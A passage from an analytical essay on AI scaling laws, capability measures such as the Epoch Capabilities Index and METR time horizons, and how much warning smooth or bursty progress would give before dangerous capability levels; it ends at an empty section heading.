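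The two groups disagreed about how to divide extra computing power between model size and data. For a tenfold increase in computing power, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2-fold. Hoffmann's group tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training used the same computing power as that of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent, over seven points more than Gopher.

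The earlier law misled developers partly because Kaplan and colleagues used the same training schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. So for years the loss had fallen smoothly but stayed higher than it needed to be, and correcting the training recipe improved models without extra computing power.

### From loss to test scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful prediction from a scaling law. Shortly after training began, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. Predicting a test score also requires knowing how the score changes with the loss, and the dispute over emergent abilities showed how irregular that relationship can be.

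OpenAI also registered a prediction for the HumanEval programming exercises before training ended, this time from models with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It used the formula:

−(average log of the pass rate) = a ÷ C^k

The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve an exercise, and a and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. Suppose a small model solves an exercise in 1 percent of attempts, and each tenfold increase in computing power halves the left side of the formula. The pass rate then rises from 1 percent to 10, 32, 56 and 75 percent, tracing most of an S-curve even though the law is smooth.

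This method requires every model, even the smallest, to solve each exercise at least once in many attempts. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest exercises and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. For anyone watching for new abilities, the exclusion matters more than that error, because new abilities would appear on the hardest exercises.

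Extrapolation would have wrongly predicted a decline on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which models judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, whatever its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Lourie and colleagues, who found smooth improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks, also show that the link between loss and scores can depend on the sample of text researchers use to measure loss. For one question-answering test, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another when the sample was ordinary web pages, but worse when it was computer code.

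Some of the irregularity comes from narrow data. One study found no trend on a reading test because the models it compared had similar losses, while a study with a wider range of losses did find a trend. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better measurement could make prediction more reliable. Their results are compatible with OpenAI's success because OpenAI trained all its models the same way and predicted performance only on exercises that small models sometimes solved, whereas Lourie and colleagues counted every task in an existing collection.

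### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-curve fitted such training better than a power law:

R = R₀ + (M − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C½ ÷ C)^B)

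R is the pass rate on problems the model has not trained on, R₀ is its starting value, and M is its ceiling. C½ is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. The curve, fitted to the first 50,000 processor hours of a training run, accurately predicted the pass rate at 100,000.

Performance ceilings differed between training methods. When Khatri and colleagues computed the network's last layer at higher numerical precision, the estimated ceiling rose from 52 to 61 percent. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings and fell behind in long ones. A plateau in reinforcement learning can therefore be the limit of one training method, and a small technical correction can raise it.

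The plateau is hard to predict. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of computing power to the first 200 training steps, and the two fits were nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, which almost doubled the computing power. The copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other followed the S-curve and leveled off.

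Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model of training, both formulas are good approximations over a limited range. A close fit to past results is therefore weak evidence about whether a plateau is near. Their forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average of all tests, but less reliable for programming and planning.

In games, whether performance follows a scaling law depends on how it is measured. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind to play two single-player games, the space shooter Starpilot and the exploration game Craftax. Raw game scores did not extrapolate well. The researchers then gave pairs of agents the same levels, counted a win for whichever scored higher, and calculated Elo ratings. The best rating rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for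 each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Game | Computing power compared with the largest run in the fit | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10 times | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Starpilot | 100 times | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10 times | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 100 times | 2,267 | 2,186 |

The longer forecasts were about 80 points too high in both games, possibly because the trend was starting to bend or because the largest runs did not have the best settings. An 80-point error changes the expected win rate by only 11 percentage points, so the forecasts were still useful.

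The overall trend also hid a local reversal. In Craftax, a larger network beat a smaller one when both had little computing power, lost to it at three times that amount, and won again at ten times. The researchers suggest that the agents were switching from fighting enemies to entering a dungeon, which earns more reward. Dropping the old skill would have freed capacity for the new one, so extra size helped little during the switch, and the smaller network could train on more of the game with the same computing power. Because the reversal depends on how a particular game gives rewards, Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

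### When the method changes

Each of these laws describes one way of training, and computing power is a much weaker guide to performance across different methods. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) compared published image-recognition networks and found that the computing power a network used per photograph explained 43 percent of the variation in ImageNet results. Adding the passage of time, as a rough stand-in for better algorithms, explained another 12 percent.

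A new method can shift the line or change its slope. In the example with α = 0.1, a method that lowers A by 21 percent saves nine tenths of the computing power at every scale. A steeper slope saves a larger share as scale grows. Suppose an old method with an exponent of 0.10 and a new one with an exponent of 0.15 perform equally well at some small scale. The new method needs a tenth of the computing power to match the old one at a thousand times that scale, and a hundredth at a million times.

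Hestness and colleagues found that different network designs and training procedures shifted the line but left its slope almost unchanged. However, the language models they compared were all recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, and the Transformer had only just appeared.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set out to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed to reach a given loss 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the components of a small modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than half. Multiplying the individual reductions gives a factor of 21.7 over an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017, but the actual combined reduction was only 7.9-fold.

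They then trained networks of increasing size. For an easy target loss, the LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as the Transformer, and for a harder one, 29 times. The changes to the Transformer since 2017, by contrast, hardly affected the slope. Extending the lines to the budgets of 2023 gives these savings:

| Change | Saving | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
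| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress comes more in bursts than smooth exponential trends suggest. The exact multipliers are uncertain because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2023. But the two largest changes still made up most of the total when the researchers varied the difference in slope by 25 percent in either direction.

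Part of the case for many small gains is that this total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better training data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many minor changes could account for the difference. But Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that the larger estimate is about ten times too high, which would leave no difference to explain. In contrast, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated efficiency from scores on many benchmarks and found somewhat faster gains than earlier work had. The concentration of gains in one design is well supported up to 2023, but the study behind that finding doesn't cover the later gains from reinforcement learning.

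A change in slope spreads an invention's gains over years. The Transformer's advantage was modest at small scale and grew with compute budgets, so its effect on the frontier would look more like a gradual acceleration than a jump. It can even look like a steady stream of inventions. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a developer who kept using the same modern Transformer and only raised the compute budget at the historical rate would appear to gain 63 percent in efficiency every year when measured against an LSTM, but nothing when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Because this kind of advantage grows with scale, researchers who test a new method only at small scale may fail to notice how important it is.

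### Hanson's case against large lumps

The economist Robin Hanson argues on the blog Overcoming Bias that innovation in machine learning doesn't come in unusually few, large advances. Research on innovation in general finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and Hanson sees no reason to expect AI to be different. If large advances are rare, one team is unlikely to leap far ahead of the rest. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that he therefore thinks human-level AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning.

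The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI progress is lumpy, because it surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge so quickly. Hanson replied that one big advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often big advances happen, just as one big earthquake shouldn't change estimates of how often big earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

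Hanson also proposed using citations to test whether machine learning is lumpier than other fields. In most disciplines, the number of citations a paper receives, divided by the average for its field and year, follows nearly the same distribution. If machine learning were lumpier, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of citations. Hanson expected that they did not, but hadn't checked the data for recent machine learning. Hanson also acknowledged that citations may depend on how a paper ranks within its field rather than on how large its advance is, in which case every field would show the same pattern however lumpy it was.

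The Transformer is a problem for Hanson's position. It appeared in the same year as AlphaGo Zero and, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, contributed more than all the other changes they counted combined. But it fits his practical conclusion better, because its inventors published it, many teams adopted it, and its benefits grew with scale.

Even if Hanson is right about the sizes of innovations, their effects can come in jumps, as they did with the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. A reader of Hanson's post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb. None of the many improvements behind it could produce a nuclear explosion alone, but together they produced one of 22 kilotons.

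### From computing power to calendar time

As with Hex, a smooth scaling law produces smooth progress over time only if computing power also grows smoothly. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. With α = 0.1, that lowers the reducible error by about 13 percent a year. If developers instead held computing power flat for two years and then raised it 17-fold at once, the error would end up the same, but the frontier curve would show a plateau followed by a 25 percent drop.

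In experiments by Zheng and colleagues on the game Craftax, Elo ratings rose steadily with computing power, but the largest run raised the published record from 20.6 to 54.0 percent of the maximum score in one step. That run used about 34 times as much game experience as the previous record holder.

The method also has to stay the same or improve in many small steps. A large shift in the line produces a jump, and a steeper slope speeds up progress. Developers also need enough data for their larger models, and the loss must still be well above its floor.

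Even then, the task score has to depend on the loss in a regular way, and a regular relationship can still produce uneven gains. At 4.1-fold growth a year, computing power increases tenfold in about 20 months. The exercise with a 1 percent pass rate would reach 10 percent after 20 months and 32 percent after 40, a gain of 9 percentage points in the first period and 22 in the second. A developer could forecast that rise only by measuring the initial 1 percent pass rate, which takes many attempts. Twenty attempts have an 18 percent chance of producing at least one success, while 500 have a 99 percent chance.

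## Does general capability rise steadily while single benchmarks jump?

A scaling law describes one training method, and models reach the top scores on most benchmarks within a few years, so researchers need a measure that spans many methods and years to find out whether AI as a whole progresses smoothly. The two best-known candidates are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Both have risen more evenly than most single benchmarks, but both sped up when reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

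### How the ECI joins short-lived tests

Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the ECI. They took the logistic curve that turns capability C and difficulty D into a score, and gave each benchmark its own slope α:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

A high slope means a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, so a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

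The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models that took more than one test link them. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1 and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50 percent on the easier test, so its capability is also 0. Model B scores 88 percent on the easier test, which corresponds to a capability of 2. It scores 12 percent on the harder test, so that test has a difficulty of 4. Model C scores 50 percent on the harder test, so its capability is 4, four units above A's.

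In practice the slopes are unknown too, so a computer searches for the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so they set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI uses the same approach with a different scale.

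The best models gained about 0.55 units a year in a roughly linear trend, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The calculation does not use release dates or computing power, so it does not force the trend to be linear.

At that steady pace, the time a benchmark takes to go from 10 to 90 percent depends only on its slope:

| Slope of the benchmark | Capability gain needed | Time at 0.55 units a year |
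|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 8 years |
| 4 | 1.1 | 2 years |
| 10 | 0.44 | about 10 months |

A benchmark with a high slope can therefore go from mostly unsolved to nearly saturated within a year while general capability grows at its usual rate.

This explanation holds only to the extent that one number can describe a model's capability, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe it. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, their formula explained 71 percent of the variation on average. Some of its errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding test SWE-bench Verified than its estimated capability implied, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A developer that concentrates on coding can therefore raise coding scores sharply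 while hardly changing the index.

### How METR fits a time horizon

The time horizon avoids arbitrary units by expressing capability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which METR now applies as follows:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task while METR times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
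2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The time horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form:

log odds of success = a − b × log₂(length)

Suppose an agent has a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, with task length in minutes. Each doubling in length lowers its log odds of success by 0.6. The log odds are zero, an even chance, when log₂(length) is 7, so the agent's time horizon is 128 minutes. An 80 percent chance of success requires log odds of about 1.4, which corresponds to a length of about 26 minutes.

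Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

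The capability and time-horizon measures largely agree. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and it explained 85 percent of the variation. Their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, close to METR's figure. It also implies that, with capability rising 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles about every four months.

### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

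In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up since 2023. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, a model has five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and can't use outside tools. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | Assumption about the pace of progress |
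|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning models and other models each have their own level and pace |
| Line with an optional bend | Changes once at most |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of the time elapsed |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
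| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite on a particular date |

A flexible curve can fit past results closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early results only, measured its errors on later results, then added one more result and repeated this. For the ECI, the first round used data up to June 2024. The main criterion was the average error over the following six months.

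Epoch also ran four versions of the analysis to check whether its conclusions depended on how it prepared the data. Developers now release models more often, which can look like faster progress, so in one version Epoch drew a straight line between successive records and scored the predictions for every day instead of every release. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

The two separate lines gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. They included a one-off jump and a pace two to three times as fast for reasoning models. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for a single sudden change. Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

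On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at the benchmark's restricted conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

The separate lines and the optional bend could have shown a slowdown, so the results are evidence that none had begun by April 2026. But none of the eight curves Epoch compared levels off toward a ceiling, as an S-curve does, so the test does not show whether a plateau was approaching.

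### Was the arrival of reasoning models a burst?

The capabilities that Ho and colleagues estimated give a rough idea of the size of the break:

| Model | Release | Reasoning model? | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 1.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 1.81 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Yes | 2.16 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 2.09 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 2.65 |

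From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, capability rose by 0.21 units in 15 months, or about 0.17 a year. OpenAI's o1-mini then added 0.35 units in three months. By AI Impacts' measure, the size of that jump is:

(2.16 − 1.81) ÷ 0.17 − 0.25 ≈ 1.8 years

That is less than half the size of the jumps in chess in 2008 and contest programming in 2024, and far below the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial.

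The change in pace mattered more. Reasoning models gained about 0.53 units a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, about twice the roughly 0.26 a year that non-reasoning models gained from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. This comparison covers only a handful of models, but the ratio is at the lower end of Epoch's range.

When Epoch ran its test, the faster pace had lasted about a year and a half without a plateau. There was no plateau before it either, since models without reasoning training were still improving. The break therefore doesn't fit a pattern of alternating bursts and flat stretches. It also fits poorly with the simplest version of smooth growth, a single straight line through all models. A succession of methods fits best, provided that reasoning training is a new S-curve that was still in its steep part.

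Reasoning training may not be the whole cause. Epoch points out that within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning and also let models use more computing power on each answer. Some of the initial jump may therefore come from the extra computing power.

### The case for a plateau

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's data fit a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. Their single S-curve, with its midpoint in June 2025, had an average squared error of 27 on the 15 models they used, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

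Much of that advantage comes from Ge and colleagues measuring error in plain time, which lets models with long horizons dominate the fit. An error of 20 percent is 0.8 minutes for a model with a four-minute horizon and 24 minutes for a model with a two-hour horizon. After squaring, the larger error counts 900 times as much. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, where both errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested their curves on the same models they used to fit them.

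The single S-curve also implies a ceiling, which can be checked against later models. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to it can't have a ceiling much above four and a half hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came later in February, was 12 hours, and even the low end of its range, which Cotra gives as 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling. The comparison is approximate because METR had changed some of its tasks in the meantime, but the gap is large.

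Ge and colleagues put more weight on their model with two S-curves:

horizon = scale × base ability × (1 + weight × reasoning ability)

The fitted midpoints were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues multiply the two abilities because reasoning is of little use without a good base model, though they say this assumption needs much more testing. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off.

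Their theorem explains why a product of S-curves can look exponential. Suppose a horizon is the product of three S-curves that reach their midpoints at regular intervals, and each curve doubles every year in its early phase. While all three are in that phase, the horizon doubles every four months. After one levels off, it doubles every six months, and after two level off, every year. Growth stops when the third levels off. Over a short period, growth at any of these stages before the last would look like a steady exponential.

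But in that example growth slows from phase to phase, while the growth METR measured has sped up. ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A product of S-curves can speed up only if a later component is steeper than the earlier ones or a new one joins, as reasoning does in the model Ge and colleagues fitted. If such components keep arriving, the forecast plateau won't happen. Ge and colleagues accept this and conclude that one can't tell from the data whether another breakthrough will come.

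### Results since the predicted turning point

In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved (METR, 2026). METR judged the model roughly on trend but could not set an upper limit on its abilities, because METR had too few hard tasks. By late September, METR considered Mythos 5.2, the next version it tested, to be a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks that a computer can check (METR, 2026).

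On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's updated time horizons, which double about every 3.6 months. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR separately estimated that Anthropic's recent pace was roughly twice its earlier one.

The plateau that Ge and colleagues projected for the second half of 2026 had not appeared by November. Their curve for reasoning passed its midpoint only five months earlier, so there has been little time to test the projection. But on that curve, growth should already have been slowing by November, and METR found no sign of that.

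The drop in doubling time from 7 to 3.6 months probably exaggerates the acceleration, because METR changed its tasks. In January 2026, it moved to a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models (METR, 2026). Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. However, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models on both versions and found that the new one spreads their estimates further apart, with a slope of 1.21 between the two versions on a logarithmic scale.

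With that slope, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Progress that doubled the old horizon in seven months would double the new one in 5.8 months. Costa's confidence interval gives a range of 5.0 to 6.9 months, so the switch to version 1.1 alone can't account for a doubling time of 3.6 months. The November update added even longer tasks, which may have shifted the scale again.

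### A firm trend with uncertain levels

METR warns that its Time Horizon 1.1 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The test has few tasks that long, and for many of them METR has only an estimate of how long people need. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the pace METR reported in November.

The doubling time is much better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although the estimate often rests on a few attempts and ignores the people who failed. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a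 factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

The trend holds because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date when models reach a given horizon by a little over four months. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would change the slope. If METR's most skilled testers tended to get the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not check this with the public data.

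A steady trend also didn't prevent a large forecasting error. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

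Another problem is that doubling a task's length doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose fairly evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

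Where difficulty barely rises with task length, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in time horizon, so steady progress can look like a burst. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than METR's current ones would avoid this problem. If difficulty barely rises between, say, one-week and one-month tasks, an ordinary improvement could quadruple the time horizon, but if it rises unusually steeply there, the horizon could stall while models keep getting better.

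Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to human time, the results nearly matched METR's published curve after they adjusted the units. The curve may therefore be a more reliable record of ability on software tasks than of task length.

Their analysis also suggests that the data contain less information than the number of runs implies. If repeated runs on the same task were independent, about 60 percent of the sets should have been all successes or all failures, but 83 percent were. Running an agent six times on one task therefore provides much less information than running it once on each of six tasks.

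### How general is the trend?

Costa's audit covers the public evidence up to August 2026 on 62 selected AI systems. Of its 71 quantitative findings, 52 came from METR. METR had measured 26 of the systems at both 50 and 80 percent success, which would account for all 52 findings. These results share tasks, methods and possible errors, so they are much weaker evidence than 52 independent studies would be. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis, and METR's share of the findings might be lower in a broader sample.

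The smooth-growth account ties capability to computing power, but the audit also found that only seven of the 62 systems had both a public estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon. METR had measured none of the 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no public estimate of computing power. Outsiders can therefore plot the capability of leading models against time much more easily than against computing power. Without those estimates, they can't tell whether a jump came from a better method or a bigger training run.

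The ECI and the time horizon use different tests and calculations, so their agreement is reassuring. But the three measures on which Epoch found acceleration lean toward programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted. The break in late 2024 may therefore be partly a burst in those two subfields.

METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. But a time horizon is informative only where tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on understanding videos, where how long a task took humans did not predict well whether a model would succeed, and a later study that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such fields, a time horizon is a poor measure of progress.

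Models also lag where work depends on judgment. Besides failing to design useful evaluations, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's report on METR's November update. In its June evaluation, METR saw Mythos 5 focus on the wrong measures of success in an open-ended research task. Naam, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, also found much shorter horizons on real work than on benchmarks.

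These results measure the level of ability, which can be low even when progress is rapid. Models solved hardly any SWE-bench tasks in 2023, before coding became one of the fastest-improving fields. To tell whether judgment is improving as fast as coding, METR would need a score that distinguishes bad evaluation designs from slightly better ones, because a count of useful designs stays at zero until a model produces one.

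Even with such scores, combining judgment and coding in one index would require deciding how much each should count. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing scale has equal steps to begin with. If coding ability rises by 2 units a year and judgment by 0.5, an index that gives coding 80 percent of the weight rises steadily by 1.7 units a year, and one that gives it 20 percent rises steadily by 0.8. If judgment then jumps by 3 units in one year, the coding-heavy index rises by 2.2 units, which looks like a modest acceleration, while the other rises by 2.8, more than three times its usual gain.

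## How much warning would each pattern give?

A capability measure helps people prepare only if AI passes an agreed alarm level on it well before becoming dangerous. The amount of warning depends on how far the alarm level is below the dangerous level, how fast AI improves, how large any jumps are and how soon someone tests new models.

### A simple model

These quantities fit into one formula:

warning time = (gap − jump) ÷ rate − testing delay

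The gap is the distance from the alarm level to the danger level, and the jump is the part of the gap that AI covers in a single step. The testing delay is the time between a model passing the alarm level and people finding out.

Suppose the alarm level is a time horizon of 16 hours and the danger level is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Nobody has shown that AI becomes dangerous at 167 hours. The danger level is 10.4 times the alarm level, or 3.4 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as METR found for the years since 2019, smooth growth takes about 24 months to get from one level to the other. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, it takes about 12 months.

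| Pattern | Doubling time | Warning without delay | Warning with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth growth | 7 months | 24 months | 21 months |
| Smooth growth | 3.6 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| Jump of 2 doublings | 3.6 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| Jump of 3.4 doublings | 3.6 months | none | none (danger level passed 3 months earlier) |

A jump of two doublings is realistic, since the jump in capability from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini equals about 1.9 doublings under Ho and colleagues' time-horizon formula. The jump of 3.4 doublings in the last row is almost twice as large, so it is an extreme case.

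The formula assumes that the whole jump lies between the two levels. If a two-doubling jump began one doubling below the alarm level, it would cover only one doubling of the gap, and the warning with no delay would be more than eight months instead of five.

The testing delay depends mainly on how often people test. If they test every six months, a model that passes the alarm level just after a test goes unnoticed for six months, and the average delay is three months. Interpreting the results takes more time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company took 25 days in August 2026 to confirm its suspicion that its model Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability.

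Measurement error adds further uncertainty. METR considers its time horizons above 16 hours unreliable, so in this example testers would struggle to tell how much of the gap remained. At the faster pace, an error of one doubling changes the estimate by 3.6 months.

### Is that enough time to respond?

A warning is long enough only if it leaves enough time to respond. In August 2026, after a security incident and the first signs of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold and many other Astra jobs were waiting for stricter security.

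Those were measures inside one company. Fixing vulnerable software across an economy or passing a law can take much longer, so a response time of six months is a moderate assumption. With a three-month testing delay, smooth growth at either pace leaves enough time to respond, but neither jump does.

The formula can also show where to put the alarm level:

gap needed = jump + rate × (response time + testing delay)

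With a doubling time of 3.6 months, nine months of response and delay span 2.5 doublings, so the alarm level has to be about 30 hours. Allowing for a jump of two doublings lowers it to about 7 hours. AI would reach that level seven months sooner, so developers would have to start paying for safeguards that much earlier, even if no jump ever came. Safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

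### Bursts at random times

So far the size of the jump was known in advance. Suppose instead that bursts arrive at random, with the same chance every month. The chance that at least one arrives during the response is:

chance of a burst = 1 − e^(−response time ÷ average time between bursts)

If bursts come at random, once every two years on average, the chance that one comes during a six-month response is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22 percent. The chance is 12 percent for a three-month response and 39 percent for a year-long one. To keep it below 5 percent, people would have to complete their response within about five weeks.

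The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of bursts, for which there is no good estimate. If only half of the bursts were large enough to cross the rest of the gap, the chance would fall from 22 percent to 12 percent. The quick review of 50 technologies suggested a big jump about once a century. At that rate, the chance of one in six months would be only 0.5 percent. But those jumps were much larger than two doublings of a time horizon, and smaller jumps are probably more common.

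### Why a plateau is weak reassurance

If bursts arrive at random, a long quiet period doesn't make the next one any more or less likely. After three years without a burst, the chance of one in the next six months is still 22 percent.

A quiet period provides some evidence about the average rate. Suppose a planner thinks it equally likely that bursts come every two years or every ten years on average. The chance of a burst in the next six months is about 14 percent. Three quiet years make the lower rate more likely, but the chance of a burst in the following six months falls only to about 9 percent.

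In Yin and Wang's model, a plateau is more reassuring, because a long wait for a record usually means a long wait still to come. But they count waits in attempts, and AI systems can make many more attempts per year than people can. A task with 1,000 attempts so far and no record in the last 500 has a median further wait of 281 attempts. If researchers make 100 attempts a year, that is almost three years, and the chance of a record within a year is 24 percent. If AI raises that to 1,000 attempts a year, the median wait falls to between three and four months, and the chance of a record within a year rises to 83 percent.

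This calculation assumes that the extra attempts are as good as the old ones, which may be false if AI systems produce many near-copies of the same idea. The next record may also be only a small improvement. Still, the fact that a plateau lasted for years while people did the research is a poor guide to how long it will last once AI does much of the research.

A curve may also flatten because the test is saturated. Anyone relying on SWE-bench Verified for warning would have missed the progress that continued after its scores leveled off.

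### When smooth growth gives little warning

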